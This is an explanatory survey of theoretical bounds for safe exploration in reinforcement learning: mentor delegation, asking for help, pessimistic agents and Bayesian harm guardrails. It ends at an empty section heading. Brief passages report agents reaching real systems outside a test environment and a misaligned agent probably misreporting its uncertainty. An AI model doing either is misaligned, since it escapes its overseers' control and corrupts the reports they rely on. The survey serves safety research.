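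Brogat-Motte and colleagues also measured how much strict thresholds limit learning in a simulated two-dimensional system. After 1,000 iterations, they compared the predicted and actual safety of 1,000 controls. The mean squared error was 0.70 with the safety and reset thresholds both set to 0.1, and 0.002 with neither requirement. Under the strict thresholds, the algorithm had tested too little of the control space to predict safety in the rest of it. The theorem does not guarantee any particular size for the certified set, which could remain small.

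Cao and colleagues' method, AutoSafe, mixes the learner's action with the action of a safe fallback policy and gives the fallback more weight as risk increases. When the weights are equal, the variance of the learner's random exploration falls to a quarter of its original value. The designer has to supply the fallback policy, just as the other two methods require a safe set or a safe control, and the robot in front of the two doors has none of these.

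### "Never fail" as an objective

A designer might replace rewards with a direct instruction, such as "never fall down the stairs". Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such instructions, with operators for "always", "eventually", "until" and "at the next step". The agent's task is to maximise the probability that its whole infinite run satisfies a given formula. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable in all finite MDPs if and only if a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. This condition excludes "never fall" but allows "do not fall in the next 100 steps".

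The proof also uses two environments. Suppose they are two buildings where the robot can cross a landing on the left or the right. In the first building, each crossing on the left has probability p of sending the robot down the stairs, and each crossing on the right has probability p of taking it to a room where it is safe forever. Otherwise it returns to where it started. In the second building, the sides are swapped. A robot that always crosses on the correct side never falls, but one that always crosses on the wrong side is certain to fall eventually, however small p is.

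With probability at least (1 − p)^N, the robot's first N samples include neither a fall nor an arrival in the safe room. Its data then fit both buildings equally well, so in at least one of them it outputs a bad policy at least half the time. To keep the failure probability below δ, it therefore needs

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

For δ = 0.01, this is about 3,900 samples if p is one in a thousand and 3.9 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every building.

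Resets and a simulator that can start from any state do not help here. The robot can try both sides any number of times, but over an infinite horizon a difference too small to detect can separate certain success from certain failure. Over 100 steps, a p of one in a million adds at most one in 10,000 to the risk of falling, which is negligible at ordinary tolerances. When Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms, the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001.

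To deal with irreversible mistakes, a designer can choose a finite horizon, discount the future, or accept whatever tolerance the algorithm achieves, which may be the vacuous value of 1. The designer can also supply knowledge about the transition probabilities.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, take the last option. They argue that the number of states and actions does not fully capture an environment's complexity, and add a parameter, the ε-recurrence time T. Within T steps, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run must have visited every state in some closed group at least twice. A closed group is a set of states that the agent cannot leave once it enters, and in which it can get from any state to any other. This condition must hold for every policy that picks its action from the current state alone. After those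 visits, the run's behaviour so far shows whether it will satisfy the objective in the long run.

The ω-PAC algorithm resembles R-MAX. It assumes unfamiliar transitions lead to certain success, runs the resulting policy for T steps from the initial state, updates its model and starts again. With high probability, its policy is more than 9ε from optimal on at most about S³AT³/ε⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

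This is a polynomial bound, but only because T is one of its inputs. If the designer does not know T, a lower limit p_min on the non-zero transition probabilities gives an upper limit on it:

T ≤ 2S ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^S).

For ten states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 740 billion steps for a single run. The true T can be far smaller. In a small grid that Perez and colleagues tested, with 12 combinations of position and task progress, T was 19. The algorithm finished in about 40 minutes, and they saw no run that ended with a suboptimal policy. One cell of that grid is a trap, which does no lasting harm in a simulation that restarts each run from the beginning. A physical robot following the same algorithm would need a reset each time it fell into the trap.

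### Does training in a closed setting make errors harmless?

Developers might avoid the problem by training an agent in a simulator or laboratory, where every mistake is reversible, and using it elsewhere only once it has learned. If a simulator reproduces the stairwell accurately, the robot can learn to avoid it without any damage, because a simulated fall uses only computing time and developers can reset the robot afterwards.

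The simulator may leave out important hazards. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step and γ is 0.999, so a policy with no accidents is worth 1,000. If the simulator omits a 0.1 per cent chance per step of a permanent fall, the policy's real value is about 500. More simulated training would not reveal the error, because every simulated run is consistent with a building that has no stairs. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably encounter new situations after deployment, where models often behave unpredictably. There the agent may again face two untried actions with no data to distinguish them.

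The simulation must also actually be isolated from outside systems, since restarting it does not undo changes made outside it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had reached real systems outside the test environment during tests.

Training in a closed setting therefore makes errors harmless only if the agent cannot affect anything outside that setting, and it protects the agent later only if the training included the dangers the agent will meet. Knowing whether these conditions hold requires knowledge about the world that the agent cannot get from its own data. Kosoy observes that somebody already has the necessary knowledge for any task a person can perform. The designer can try to write it down as a formal specification, or let the agent ask a mentor before it acts.

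## Bounds for agents that can ask for help or decline to act

The two-door problem is easy with a mentor who knows the building. If the robot lets the mentor choose and the mentor picks door A, the robot reaches the good room and learns which building it is in. The hard part is deciding when to ask. A robot that asks at every step is as safe as its mentor but never learns to work alone. If it stops asking too early, it may reach another door nobody has told it about.

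### Delegating to a mentor who avoids traps

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent has one extra action, which is to delegate to a mentor. When it delegates, the mentor chooses an action, which affects the environment as if the agent had taken it. The agent observes the mentor's action and the resulting state.

The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each describes the transition probabilities and also how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. The agent already knows the rewards. The mentor has to meet two conditions in every state:

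- The mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap.
- With probability greater than p, the mentor takes an action that is optimal in the long run.

Such a mentor can be mediocre. With p = 0.05, the mentor may choose a slow but safe detour almost 95 per cent of the time.

Because the mentor never enters traps, any action the mentor sometimes takes is safe. The agent can therefore certify an action without knowing what it does, as long as it knows that the mentor might take it. The algorithm works as follows:

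1. Give all N hypotheses equal probability.
2. At the start of each interval, draw one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, and adopt a policy that is optimal if that hypothesis is true. This is called posterior sampling.
3. Before each action, check every hypothesis still on the list. If the mentor might take that action under all of them, take it. Otherwise, delegate.
4. Update the probabilities using the new state and any choice the mentor made. Remove hypotheses whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

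Suppose the robot in front of the two doors draws building 1, where door A is the right choice. The mentor would never go through door A in building 2, so the robot lets the mentor choose. The mentor's choice then rules out one of the buildings, and the robot never has to ask about these doors again.

The same reasoning limits the number of delegations in general. The agent delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so each delegation gives it, on average, information of at least order ηp. The agent's initial uncertainty about N equally likely hypotheses is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηp).

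The agent removes unlikely hypotheses because otherwise even one with a probability of one in a billion could force it to delegate. But it may remove the true hypothesis, with probability at most η(N − 1), and then enter a trap. A larger η makes the agent delegate less often but increases this risk.

Kosoy sets η in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the length of the intervals in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Whichever hypothesis is true, the regret is then at most a constant times

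B = (1 − γ)^(1/4) × [N⁶ ln N (1/p + A)(t + 1)]^(1/4).

This is normalised regret, which is at most 1. A is the number of actions, and t measures how costly a recoverable error can be. The probability of more than K delegations is at most a constant times B + M/K, where

M = (1 − γ)^(−1/4) × [N⁶ (ln N)³ (1/p + A)³]^(1/4).

Apart from logarithmic factors, both B and M grow like N^(3/2). If the soft horizon 1/(1 − γ) is 10⁸ steps and we ignore everything except γ and this power of N, the regret bound is about 0.03 and the number of delegations about 280 for two hypotheses, rising to 0.32 and about 3,200 for ten. For 100 hypotheses, the regret bound is 10, which is vacuous. Each doubling of N requires a horizon 64 times as long to keep the same regret bound. A robot unsure about only seven yes-or-no facts already has 128 hypotheses. A factor of N in this growth comes from turning a bound on the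 average over all hypotheses into one that holds for each of them.

The bound compares the agent with the best policy, so the agent may have to outperform its mentor. If all actions are safe, even a mentor who picks actions at random meets both conditions when p is below 1/A. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would lose a constant share of the value.

Maillard and colleagues (2019) instead studied an agent that asks for roll-outs, which are trial runs from its current state, according to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024). The bound for this agent contains a parameter γ*, which roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the regret and the number of roll-outs grow in proportion to the length of the run.

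Both methods assume finitely many states, so over a long enough run an agent could ask for help once in each. A robot that steers by camera cannot do that and needs some way to apply old advice to new states.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al.) replaces the list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity. A state is a vector of n numbers, and there can be infinitely many states. The agent acts for T steps without resets. It never uses observed rewards and learns only from seeing what the mentor does when asked. The mentor follows a fixed policy π, which need not be optimal. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns than the mentor would have earned from the same starting state.

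The analysis first considers only catastrophe. Let μ_t(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s avoids catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of surviving the whole run is the product

μ₁(s₁, a₁) × μ₂(s₂, a₂) × … × μ_T(s_T, a_T).

Small risks add up in such a product. An extra risk of one in 100 million per step gives a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over 100 million steps. The total extra risk must therefore approach zero as T grows, not just the average per step.

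Plaut and colleagues measure the total by the expected difference between the logarithms of two products, one for the mentor's actions and one for the agent's, both taken over the states the agent visits. If the mentor's actions would give a survival probability of 0.99 and the difference is 0.01, the agent survives with probability 0.98.

To limit this difference, they assume local generalization. For some constant L, and for all states s and s′,

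|μ_t(s, π(s)) − μ_t(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

Suppose the mentor told the robot to brake when it was 2 metres from a stairwell, and the robot is now 2.1 metres away. If L is 0.01 per metre, braking now is at most 0.001 riskier than whatever the mentor would do at 2.1 metres. The mentor might steer away there instead. The assumption only requires both actions to be almost equally safe near the point where the mentor switches from one to the other.

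At each step, the agent does the following:

1. A default learning algorithm, which would work well if catastrophes were impossible, proposes an action.
2. Among the stored states where the mentor chose that same action, the agent finds the nearest one.
3. If the distance to it is greater than a threshold r, the agent asks, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state and the action.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. On a random share of these familiar steps it also asks the mentor, so that the default algorithm can learn from the answer.

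The agent has to compare its current state with states where the mentor took the same action the agent is considering, because the mentor turning left in a nearby state is no evidence that turning right is safe.

### From predicting the mentor to earning reward

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

In the easiest problem, the agent predicts the mentor's action and sees the right answer after every prediction. Suppose there are two actions and 1,024 candidate policies, and the mentor's policy is one of them (realizability). An agent that follows the majority of the policies that have made no errors so far makes at most ten mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining policies.

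For infinite policy classes, a dimension d replaces this count. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that even the best learner may have to make when an adversary chooses the states. It is infinite for some simple classes, such as "brake when closer than x metres", because the adversary can keep choosing distances close to the unknown x. The VC dimension is the largest number of states on which the class can produce every combination of the two actions, and it is only 1 for the braking class. Using the VC dimension requires smoothness, meaning that no set of states is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed reference distribution. The number of mistakes is then at most of the order of d ln T + 1/σ.

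The first reduction covers an agent that learns from only some of the answers. If it asks at random on an average of k out of T steps, its expected number of mistakes is at most T/k times the bound for k steps with full answers. An agent that would make ten mistakes with full answers may make 1,000 if it asks on 1 per cent of steps.

The second reduction accounts for the risk of catastrophe. The agent copies the mentor on unfamiliar steps, which adds no risk. Each mistake on a familiar step adds at most Lr, so the total extra risk is at most Lr times the number of mistakes. Dividing this by μ₀, the smallest survival probability any action can have, gives a bound on the difference in logarithms.

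A smaller r lowers the risk but makes more states unfamiliar. Covering an n-dimensional region of diameter D with balls of radius r takes on the order of (D/r)ⁿ balls, and the number of questions about unfamiliar states grows at that rate. The agent may also ask twice in nearly the same state if the default algorithm proposes one action and the mentor takes another. Each repeat involves a mistake by the default algorithm, so the limit on its mistakes also limits the repeats.

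Plaut and colleagues choose k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and r = T^(−1/(n+1)). With 1/σ left out in the Littlestone case, the bounds are then, up to constants,

extra catastrophe risk ≤ (L/μ₀) × T^(−1/(2n+2)) × (d ln T + 1/σ),

number of questions ≤ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ]),

where D is the diameter of the set of states the agent visits. Both statements concern averages over runs. As T grows, the total extra risk approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks.

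The third reduction adds reward, since an agent can avoid catastrophe without doing its job. For example, a robot that never leaves the mail room avoids falling down the stairs but delivers no mail. The agent never observes μ, so it behaves the same way for every μ, and the catastrophe bound holds for all of them at once, including ones unrelated to accidents. The proof can therefore let μ be the probability that the next state lies in some chosen set, such as the office. If the agent does almost as well as the mentor for every such set, it must visit almost the same states with almost the same probabilities. This requires local generalization for the transition probabilities too.

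The regret then splits into two parts. One part is the difference between the rewards that the mentor's actions would earn in the mentor's states and in the agent's states. The other is the difference between the mentor's actions and the agent's in the states the agent visits. If R is the bound on total extra risk, measured by adding up differences in μ instead of logarithms, the two parts are at most TR and R when the rewards also satisfy local generalization. A refined version of the argument removes the assumption about rewards. The final theorem, again up to constants, is

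regret against the mentor ≤ L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d ln T + 1/σ),

with the same bound on questions as before. The average loss per step therefore approaches zero in an environment that may contain traps. According to Plaut and colleagues, earlier work with mentors, such as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, mostly dealt with safety alone.

### The rates in numbers

Suppose the run lasts T = 10⁸ steps, which is just over three years at one step per second. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help and the extra-risk factor are both T^(−1/(2n+2)).

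| Numbers describing a state (n) | Threshold r | Questions | Share of steps | Extra-risk factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 million | 1% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10 million | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 43 million | 43% | 0.43 |

With one number per state, the robot asks for help about once every 100 seconds. With ten, it asks about once every 2.3 seconds and could still be far less safe than its mentor. Reducing both the rate of asking and the safety gap to 1 per cent with ten numbers per state would require a run of 10⁴⁴ steps.

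The constants can make the bound in the first row much weaker. If d is 10, the factor d ln T is about 184, and the extra-risk bound rises from 0.01 to 1.84 even if every other constant is 1. The agent's chance of survival could then be as low as 16 per cent of the mentor's.

The theorem's settings are not the best for small n, and the general bound allows any r. With one number per state, lowering r to 0.000001 adds about a million questions and cuts the extra-risk factor from 0.01 to 0.0001. With ten numbers per state, about the same proportional increase in questions lowers the factor only from 0.43 to 0.40.

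In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, Plaut and colleagues prove that the limit on the complexity of the mentor's policy is essential. Without it, any algorithm whose rate of asking for help approaches zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never does. This is true even when local generalization holds, each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent knows all the states in advance.

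The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections, and a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each. Suppose there are a million sections, L is 1, and the agent may ask 10,000 questions in 10⁸ steps. The agent never asks about at least 99 per cent of the sections, so it is wrong on about half of its steps there. Each wrong action adds an average risk of one in four million, but the agent's chance of surviving the whole run is about four in a million.

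### Declining to act without a mentor

An agent may have no mentor, or the mentor may take too long to answer. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that can only act or abstain. At each step, the agent observes an input x, described by n numbers. If it abstains, it earns 0. If it acts, it follows a policy it learned earlier, and its expected reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

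Suppose a robot learned to drive on dry carpet and now has to deliver parcels across other floors. It can commit to driving across a floor or abstain by leaving the parcel for a person to carry. Each floor is represented by a point x, whose distance from the origin measures how much the floor differs from the training carpet. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing earns a positive reward at the origin, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. The robot learns about a floor only by driving on it.

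Their two negative results show that the robot must be cautious, but also that caution is sometimes not enough.

Suppose the chance of meeting a floor at distance x or more is 1/x, for x above 1. The mean distance is then infinite, because each doubling of the distance adds the same amount to the mean. If the reward for committing is 1 − Lx, a robot that always commits on its first step has infinite expected regret. Many standard bandit algorithms do this, because they begin by trying every action once. The expected regret is still infinite if the robot waits for a fixed number of steps before committing, or if it commits on the first step with only a fixed probability.

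In the other negative result, every input lies at distance T from the origin. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, committing always earns 1 in one world and 1 − 1,000 = −999 in the other. A robot that never commits forgoes 1,000 over the run in the first world, while a robot that commits even once loses 999 in the second. The robot can't tell the worlds apart without committing, so no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

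The positive result applies when the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The agent abstains whenever an input is farther than about ln T from the origin. It divides the region inside this radius into bins of width T^(−1/(n+2)) and tracks the average reward in each. It commits in a bin until the average is more negative than chance and variation within the bin could explain, then abstains there permanently.

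Inside the trusted region, then, the agent is as optimistic as R-MAX. It can afford to be, because the region grows so slowly with T. For T = 10⁸ the radius is about 18, so with L = 1 the expected loss from one bad commitment is about 18 at most. The expected regret is of the order of

(L + v) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where v measures the noise in the rewards. The last term counts the good opportunities that the agent misses because it always abstains outside the trusted region. With the distribution in which the chance of a distance of x or more is 1/x, about 5 per cent of inputs lie outside.

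Regret grows more slowly than T for every fixed distribution, but the logarithms make the bound much larger. With L + v = 1, n = 1 and T = 10⁸, the first term gives an average regret of 0.002 per step without the logarithms and 0.73 with them. For comparison, an agent that always abstained would have a regret of at most 1 per step.

This model also has no traps. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 steps, but the agent can make up for it in a run of a million. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their errors are irreparable only for a given T, and suggest studying states from which there is no escape. The bound does not replace a mentor for a robot that can fall and never get up.

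### Mentors who make mistakes

Human mentors make mistakes. Bounds on an agent's performance relative to its mentor's still hold when this happens, but they may guarantee very little. A mentor whose actions fail once in a billion steps has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a run of 10⁸ steps. At one failure per million steps, survival is practically impossible, both for the mentor and for an agent that matches it.

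Plaut and colleagues acknowledge in *Avoiding Catastrophe* that their guarantee becomes trivial with such a mentor. They argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid an application if nobody can provide one. They add that the bound still limits how quickly the agent becomes unsafe.

Kosoy's guarantee is more sensitive to the mentor's mistakes because it assumes the mentor never enters a trap. Suppose a tired mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of taking a dangerous action. The correct hypothesis then includes that action among those the mentor might take. If the other remaining hypotheses do too, the agent regards the action as safe and can take it without asking whenever its current policy recommends it.

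Mentors can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a floor collapses after 100,000 crossings, and the mentor, unaware of this, sends the robot across it every day. In Kosoy's model, this mentor breaks the rule about traps, so the guarantee no longer applies. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the robot copies the mentor and has no regret, because the mentor's own run would have ended the same way. If the robot's description of the state leaves out the wear on the floor, the last crossing also looks just like the earlier ones, so the robot has no reason to ask again before making it.

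The best available guarantee is that the agent does little more harm than its mentor would have done. This is useful when the mentor is a surgeon with a long record of performing the same operation, but much less reassuring when the task is so new that nobody knows its long-term effects.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

The threshold rule also depends on measuring distances between states correctly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres across, which usually carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, local generalization could fail for a description that records the size. They argue that a better description would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent does not need to know this description or L, only a way to get the distance to the nearest relevant stored state.

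That reply requires whoever builds the distance measure to know already which small differences are dangerous. Errors in the measure also weaken the guarantee. If its distances are 100 times too small, the agent treats states up to 100r away as familiar. When each state is a single number and T = 10⁸, this raises the extra-risk factor from 0.01 to 1. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar states and that building one is a major open problem.

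Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes experiments on this problem with the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95 per cent of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the right wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level, and compared several rules for deciding when to do so.

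Two sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than handing over at random at the start of a level. Two simple rules did best. One handed over when the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and the other did so with a fixed probability at every step. The fixed-probability rule worked because an agent still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin, and running to the wall does no harm in this game. The rule would not protect an agent whose wrong goal was dangerous. None of the rules had more than moderate success, so the experiment gives little evidence that current detectors can supply the distances the theorem requires.

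Another of Plaut's projects tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with more encouraging results. The probability a model gave to its chosen answer helped predict whether the answer was right, even for chat models, whose probabilities are poorly calibrated (answers given 90 per cent probability, for example, are not right 90 per cent of the time). More capable models had more informative probabilities. But these were single questions, and a sequence of actions may be harder to judge.

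Some agents might also recognise an unfamiliar situation and still not ask for help. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent, whose goals differ from its designers', would probably misreport its uncertainty. He wants to use asking for help in training, so that an agent unsure of its true objective has a reason to ask about it. He does not offer it as a way to catch a misaligned agent after deployment.

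### The cost of asking

Even with a good mentor and a perfect distance measure, the agent may ask too often. A million questions at one minute each would take a person more than eight years of full-time work to answer. The mentor also has to answer in time, before the robot reaches the stairs.

The rates in the theorem are high largely because the agent's questions have to cover the whole space of states. Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent a set of recorded demonstrations at the start would considerably reduce the number of questions, but they have not proved a bound for this case. If the states an agent meets vary in only a few important ways, describing them with fewer numbers would also lower the rate. With n = 3 instead of 10, the rate in the 10⁸-step example falls from 43 to 10 per cent.

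Plaut argues that people should not deploy agents in high-stakes settings where they cannot at least partly supervise them. He expects that commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway, so he studies caution without a mentor. When a mentor is slow to respond, he suggests that the agent do nothing or follow a safe fallback policy until help arrives. A robot in a corridor can stop and wait, but a fast-moving car or a surgeon halfway through an operation may have no safe way to pause.

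In an experiment that Plaut supervised, language models carried out 144 simulated tasks with software tools, some with instructions that let them quit. Another language model scored each run for safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3. Instructions that specified when to quit raised the average safety score of 12 models by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Just mentioning that quitting was possible raised safety by 0.17. The experiment did not test instructions to be careful that left out quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement in safety.

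## Bounds from the worst plausible model of the world

The threshold rule of Plaut and colleagues requires a reliable measure of how far apart two states are. An agent does not need this measure if it keeps a list of complete models of its environment. Before acting, it checks what would happen under the worst model that is still plausible given the data.

### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Its list of world-models may be countably infinite. Each model gives the probability of every next observation and reward given the agent's whole history, so the environment doesn't have to be an MDP.

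Each model starts with a prior probability above zero. After every step, the agent uses Bayes' rule to compute each model's posterior probability. It multiplies the model's current probability by the probability the model assigned to what just happened, then rescales the products to sum to 1.

A number β between 0 and 1 sets the degree of pessimism. The agent chooses its policy in three steps:

1. Rank the models by posterior probability, and keep the most probable ones until their total exceeds β.
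2. For each policy, find its lowest value under any of the models kept.
3. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose the delivery robot knows that 80 per cent of parcels sent through the old corridor arrive on time, and it has three models of the new corridor.

| Model of the new corridor | Posterior | Share of parcels on time |
|---|---|---|
| Usually clear | 60% | 0.9 |
| Often crowded | 37% | 0.7 |
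| Ends in a stairwell | 3% | 0 |

With β = 0.5, the robot keeps only the "usually clear" model and takes the new corridor. With β = 0.95, it also keeps "often crowded", under which the new corridor is worth 0.7, so the robot stays with the old one. It takes the stairwell into account only if β is at least 0.97.

A robot this cautious might never find out that the new corridor is good, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and computes the value X of letting that mentor act in that world. The agent defers to the mentor if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, where Y is its own worst-case value and Z is a positive random number (for example, uniform between 0 and 2).

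In this example, each delivery is a single decision, and the robot is sure that the mentor would use the new corridor. With β = 0.95, Y is 0.8. The robot draws the "usually clear" model 60 per cent of the time, which makes X = 0.9. It then defers if Z is below 0.1, which has a probability of 5 per cent, so it defers on 3 per cent of deliveries overall. If the corridor is usually clear, the mentor's trips eventually raise that model's posterior above 0.95, and the robot starts using the corridor on its own.

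The rule about Y = 0 solves the problem of the two unmarked doors. If each building has a posterior of one half, the robot keeps both models, and each door has a worst-case value of 0. The robot therefore lets the mentor choose.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. They don't bound how long this takes, and they note that nobody has found finite performance bounds for environments this general.

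### How far the posterior of the truth can fall

The agent is safe only while its list of plausible models includes the true one, and an unlucky run of data can make the true model look implausible. Cohen and Hutter limit this risk by showing that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true model never falls below δ times its prior. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same result to bound harm.

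The proof is based on the reciprocal of the true model's posterior probability. Suppose a coin is fair, and the only rival model is a coin that always lands heads. Each model has a prior of one half, so the reciprocal starts at 2. After heads, the true model's posterior is 1/3 and the reciprocal is 3. After tails, both are 1. The two results are equally likely, so the average reciprocal is still 2.

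The same holds for any list of models. Let w_j be the current posterior of model j and p_j(z) the probability that it gives to the next observation z, with stars marking the true model. After observation z, the reciprocal is

Σ_j w_j p_j(z) / (w* p*(z)).

We average this reciprocal over the possible observations by multiplying it by p*(z) and summing over z. The factor p*(z) cancels. Each model's probabilities sum to at most 1 over the observations that are possible in the true environment, so the average is at most 1/w*, which means the reciprocal does not rise on average.

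Ville's inequality extends Markov's inequality to a whole run. If a non-negative quantity never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Setting k = 1/δ gives the result. The proof does not assume independent data, so the result holds for an agent whose decisions determine what it observes.

### Events without precedent

Unlike a penalty for falling down the stairs, Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem does not require the designer to know that there are stairs. Let E be any event that has not yet happened, such as the robot's first fall, and let μ be the true environment. The proof uses an invented model, μ_E, which is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. If w(μ_E) is the prior of this model, then

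P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E).

Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posteriors stays constant. The posterior of μ_E therefore stays above δ times its prior with probability at least 1 − δ. If 1 − β is smaller than this bound, the models the agent leaves out have too little total probability to include μ_E, so the agent keeps μ_E. Any policy that causes E at the next step then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent either prefers another policy or, if every policy has a worst-case value of 0, defers to the mentor.

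The theorem needs these assumptions:

- The true environment is on the agent's list.
- The list contains every model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory, and checking whether E has happened fits within those limits. This ensures that μ_E is on the list too.
- The rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some fixed positive amount.

The mentor may still cause E, so the designer has to trust the mentor not to.

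The required pessimism can be extreme. If μ_E has a prior of one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee needs β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that an initial period in which the mentor makes all the decisions could raise the probability of the true model μ. But it cannot raise the probability of μ_E relative to μ, because the two models agree about everything observed so far. Suppose the prior halves with each extra bit needed to describe a model, and E takes 100 bits to describe. Then, however much the agent has learned, μ_E is about 10³⁰ times less probable than μ, and a 99 per cent guarantee requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻³² or less.

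The theorem also covers harmless events. "The robot enters the new corridor" is an unprecedented event with a short description, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot leaves the first entry to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent could still outperform people, who often miss patterns that their observations support with 99 per cent confidence. But at β = 0.99, the guarantee is vacuous for every event whose μ_E has a prior of 0.01 or less. The theorem rules out most accidents only at a level of pessimism far above the one at which they expect good performance.

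The computation is even less feasible. Cohen and Hutter's approximate algorithm examines every possible history until discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. For a robot with four moves, ten positions and two possible rewards, each step has 80 possible combinations of move, position and reward. With γ = 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm must search 59 steps ahead, through about 10¹¹² histories. Cohen and Hutter accept that the agent is tractable only with very simple models, and hope that practical approximations will keep its good properties.

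### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues use the same lemma for a guardrail, which checks the actions another agent proposes. They treat harm as an event that either happens or does not, and the guardrail rejects any action whose probability of harm might be too high. They call the models "theories".

Let h_i be the probability of harm from the proposed action under theory i, and h* the probability under the true theory, whose prior is p*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth satisfies w* ≥ δp* at every step, so

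h* = w*h*/w* ≤ w*h*/(δp*) ≤ max_i (w_i h_i)/(δp*).

The last step holds because the maximum is over a set of theories that includes the true one. The guardrail works without identifying the true theory, but it needs a lower bound on that theory's prior.

Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so the divisor is their product, 0.0005. A theory with a posterior of 0.001 that predicts certain harm gives a value of 0.001/0.0005 = 2, which makes the bound vacuous. If that theory's posterior falls to 0.00001, its value falls to 0.02. The bound is the largest value given by any theory, so it equals 0.02 if no other theory gives a larger one.

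Probable theories can also make the bound vacuous. The bound multiplies each theory's posterior-weighted harm by 2,000. If the robot is nearly certain of a theory that predicts harm once in 2,000 tries, that theory contributes about 1, which is too high for the bound to be a useful limit.

Bengio and colleagues therefore derive a sharper bound. They rank the theories by posterior and keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δp*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always kept. Its harm probability is then at most the highest among the theories kept, so the bound requires no division. With α just below 0.0005, the guardrail keeps the theory with a posterior of 0.001, and the bound is 1. If that theory's posterior is 0.00001 instead, the guardrail drops it, and an action that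 causes harm once in 2,000 tries under every remaining theory gets a bound of 0.0005.

A simpler bound is available when the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution and no two theories predict the same distribution. The posterior of the true theory then converges to 1. Once the true theory is the most probable, the guardrail can pick the theory with the largest product w_i h_i and use its h_i as the bound. That theory's posterior is no larger than the true theory's, so its product can be the largest only if its harm probability is at least h*. This bound does not depend on δ or p*. However, it holds only after an unspecified number of observations, and an agent that changes its policy as it learns does not produce independent data.

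More data does not always tighten the general bound. Suppose a rival theory makes the same predictions as the true theory, except that it predicts harm from an action nobody has tried. No other action can provide evidence against it. If its prior is a thousandth of the true theory's, its posterior stays at the same fraction, and the bound for the untried action remains vacuous even when the true theory is otherwise almost certain. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour.

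### The exploding bandit

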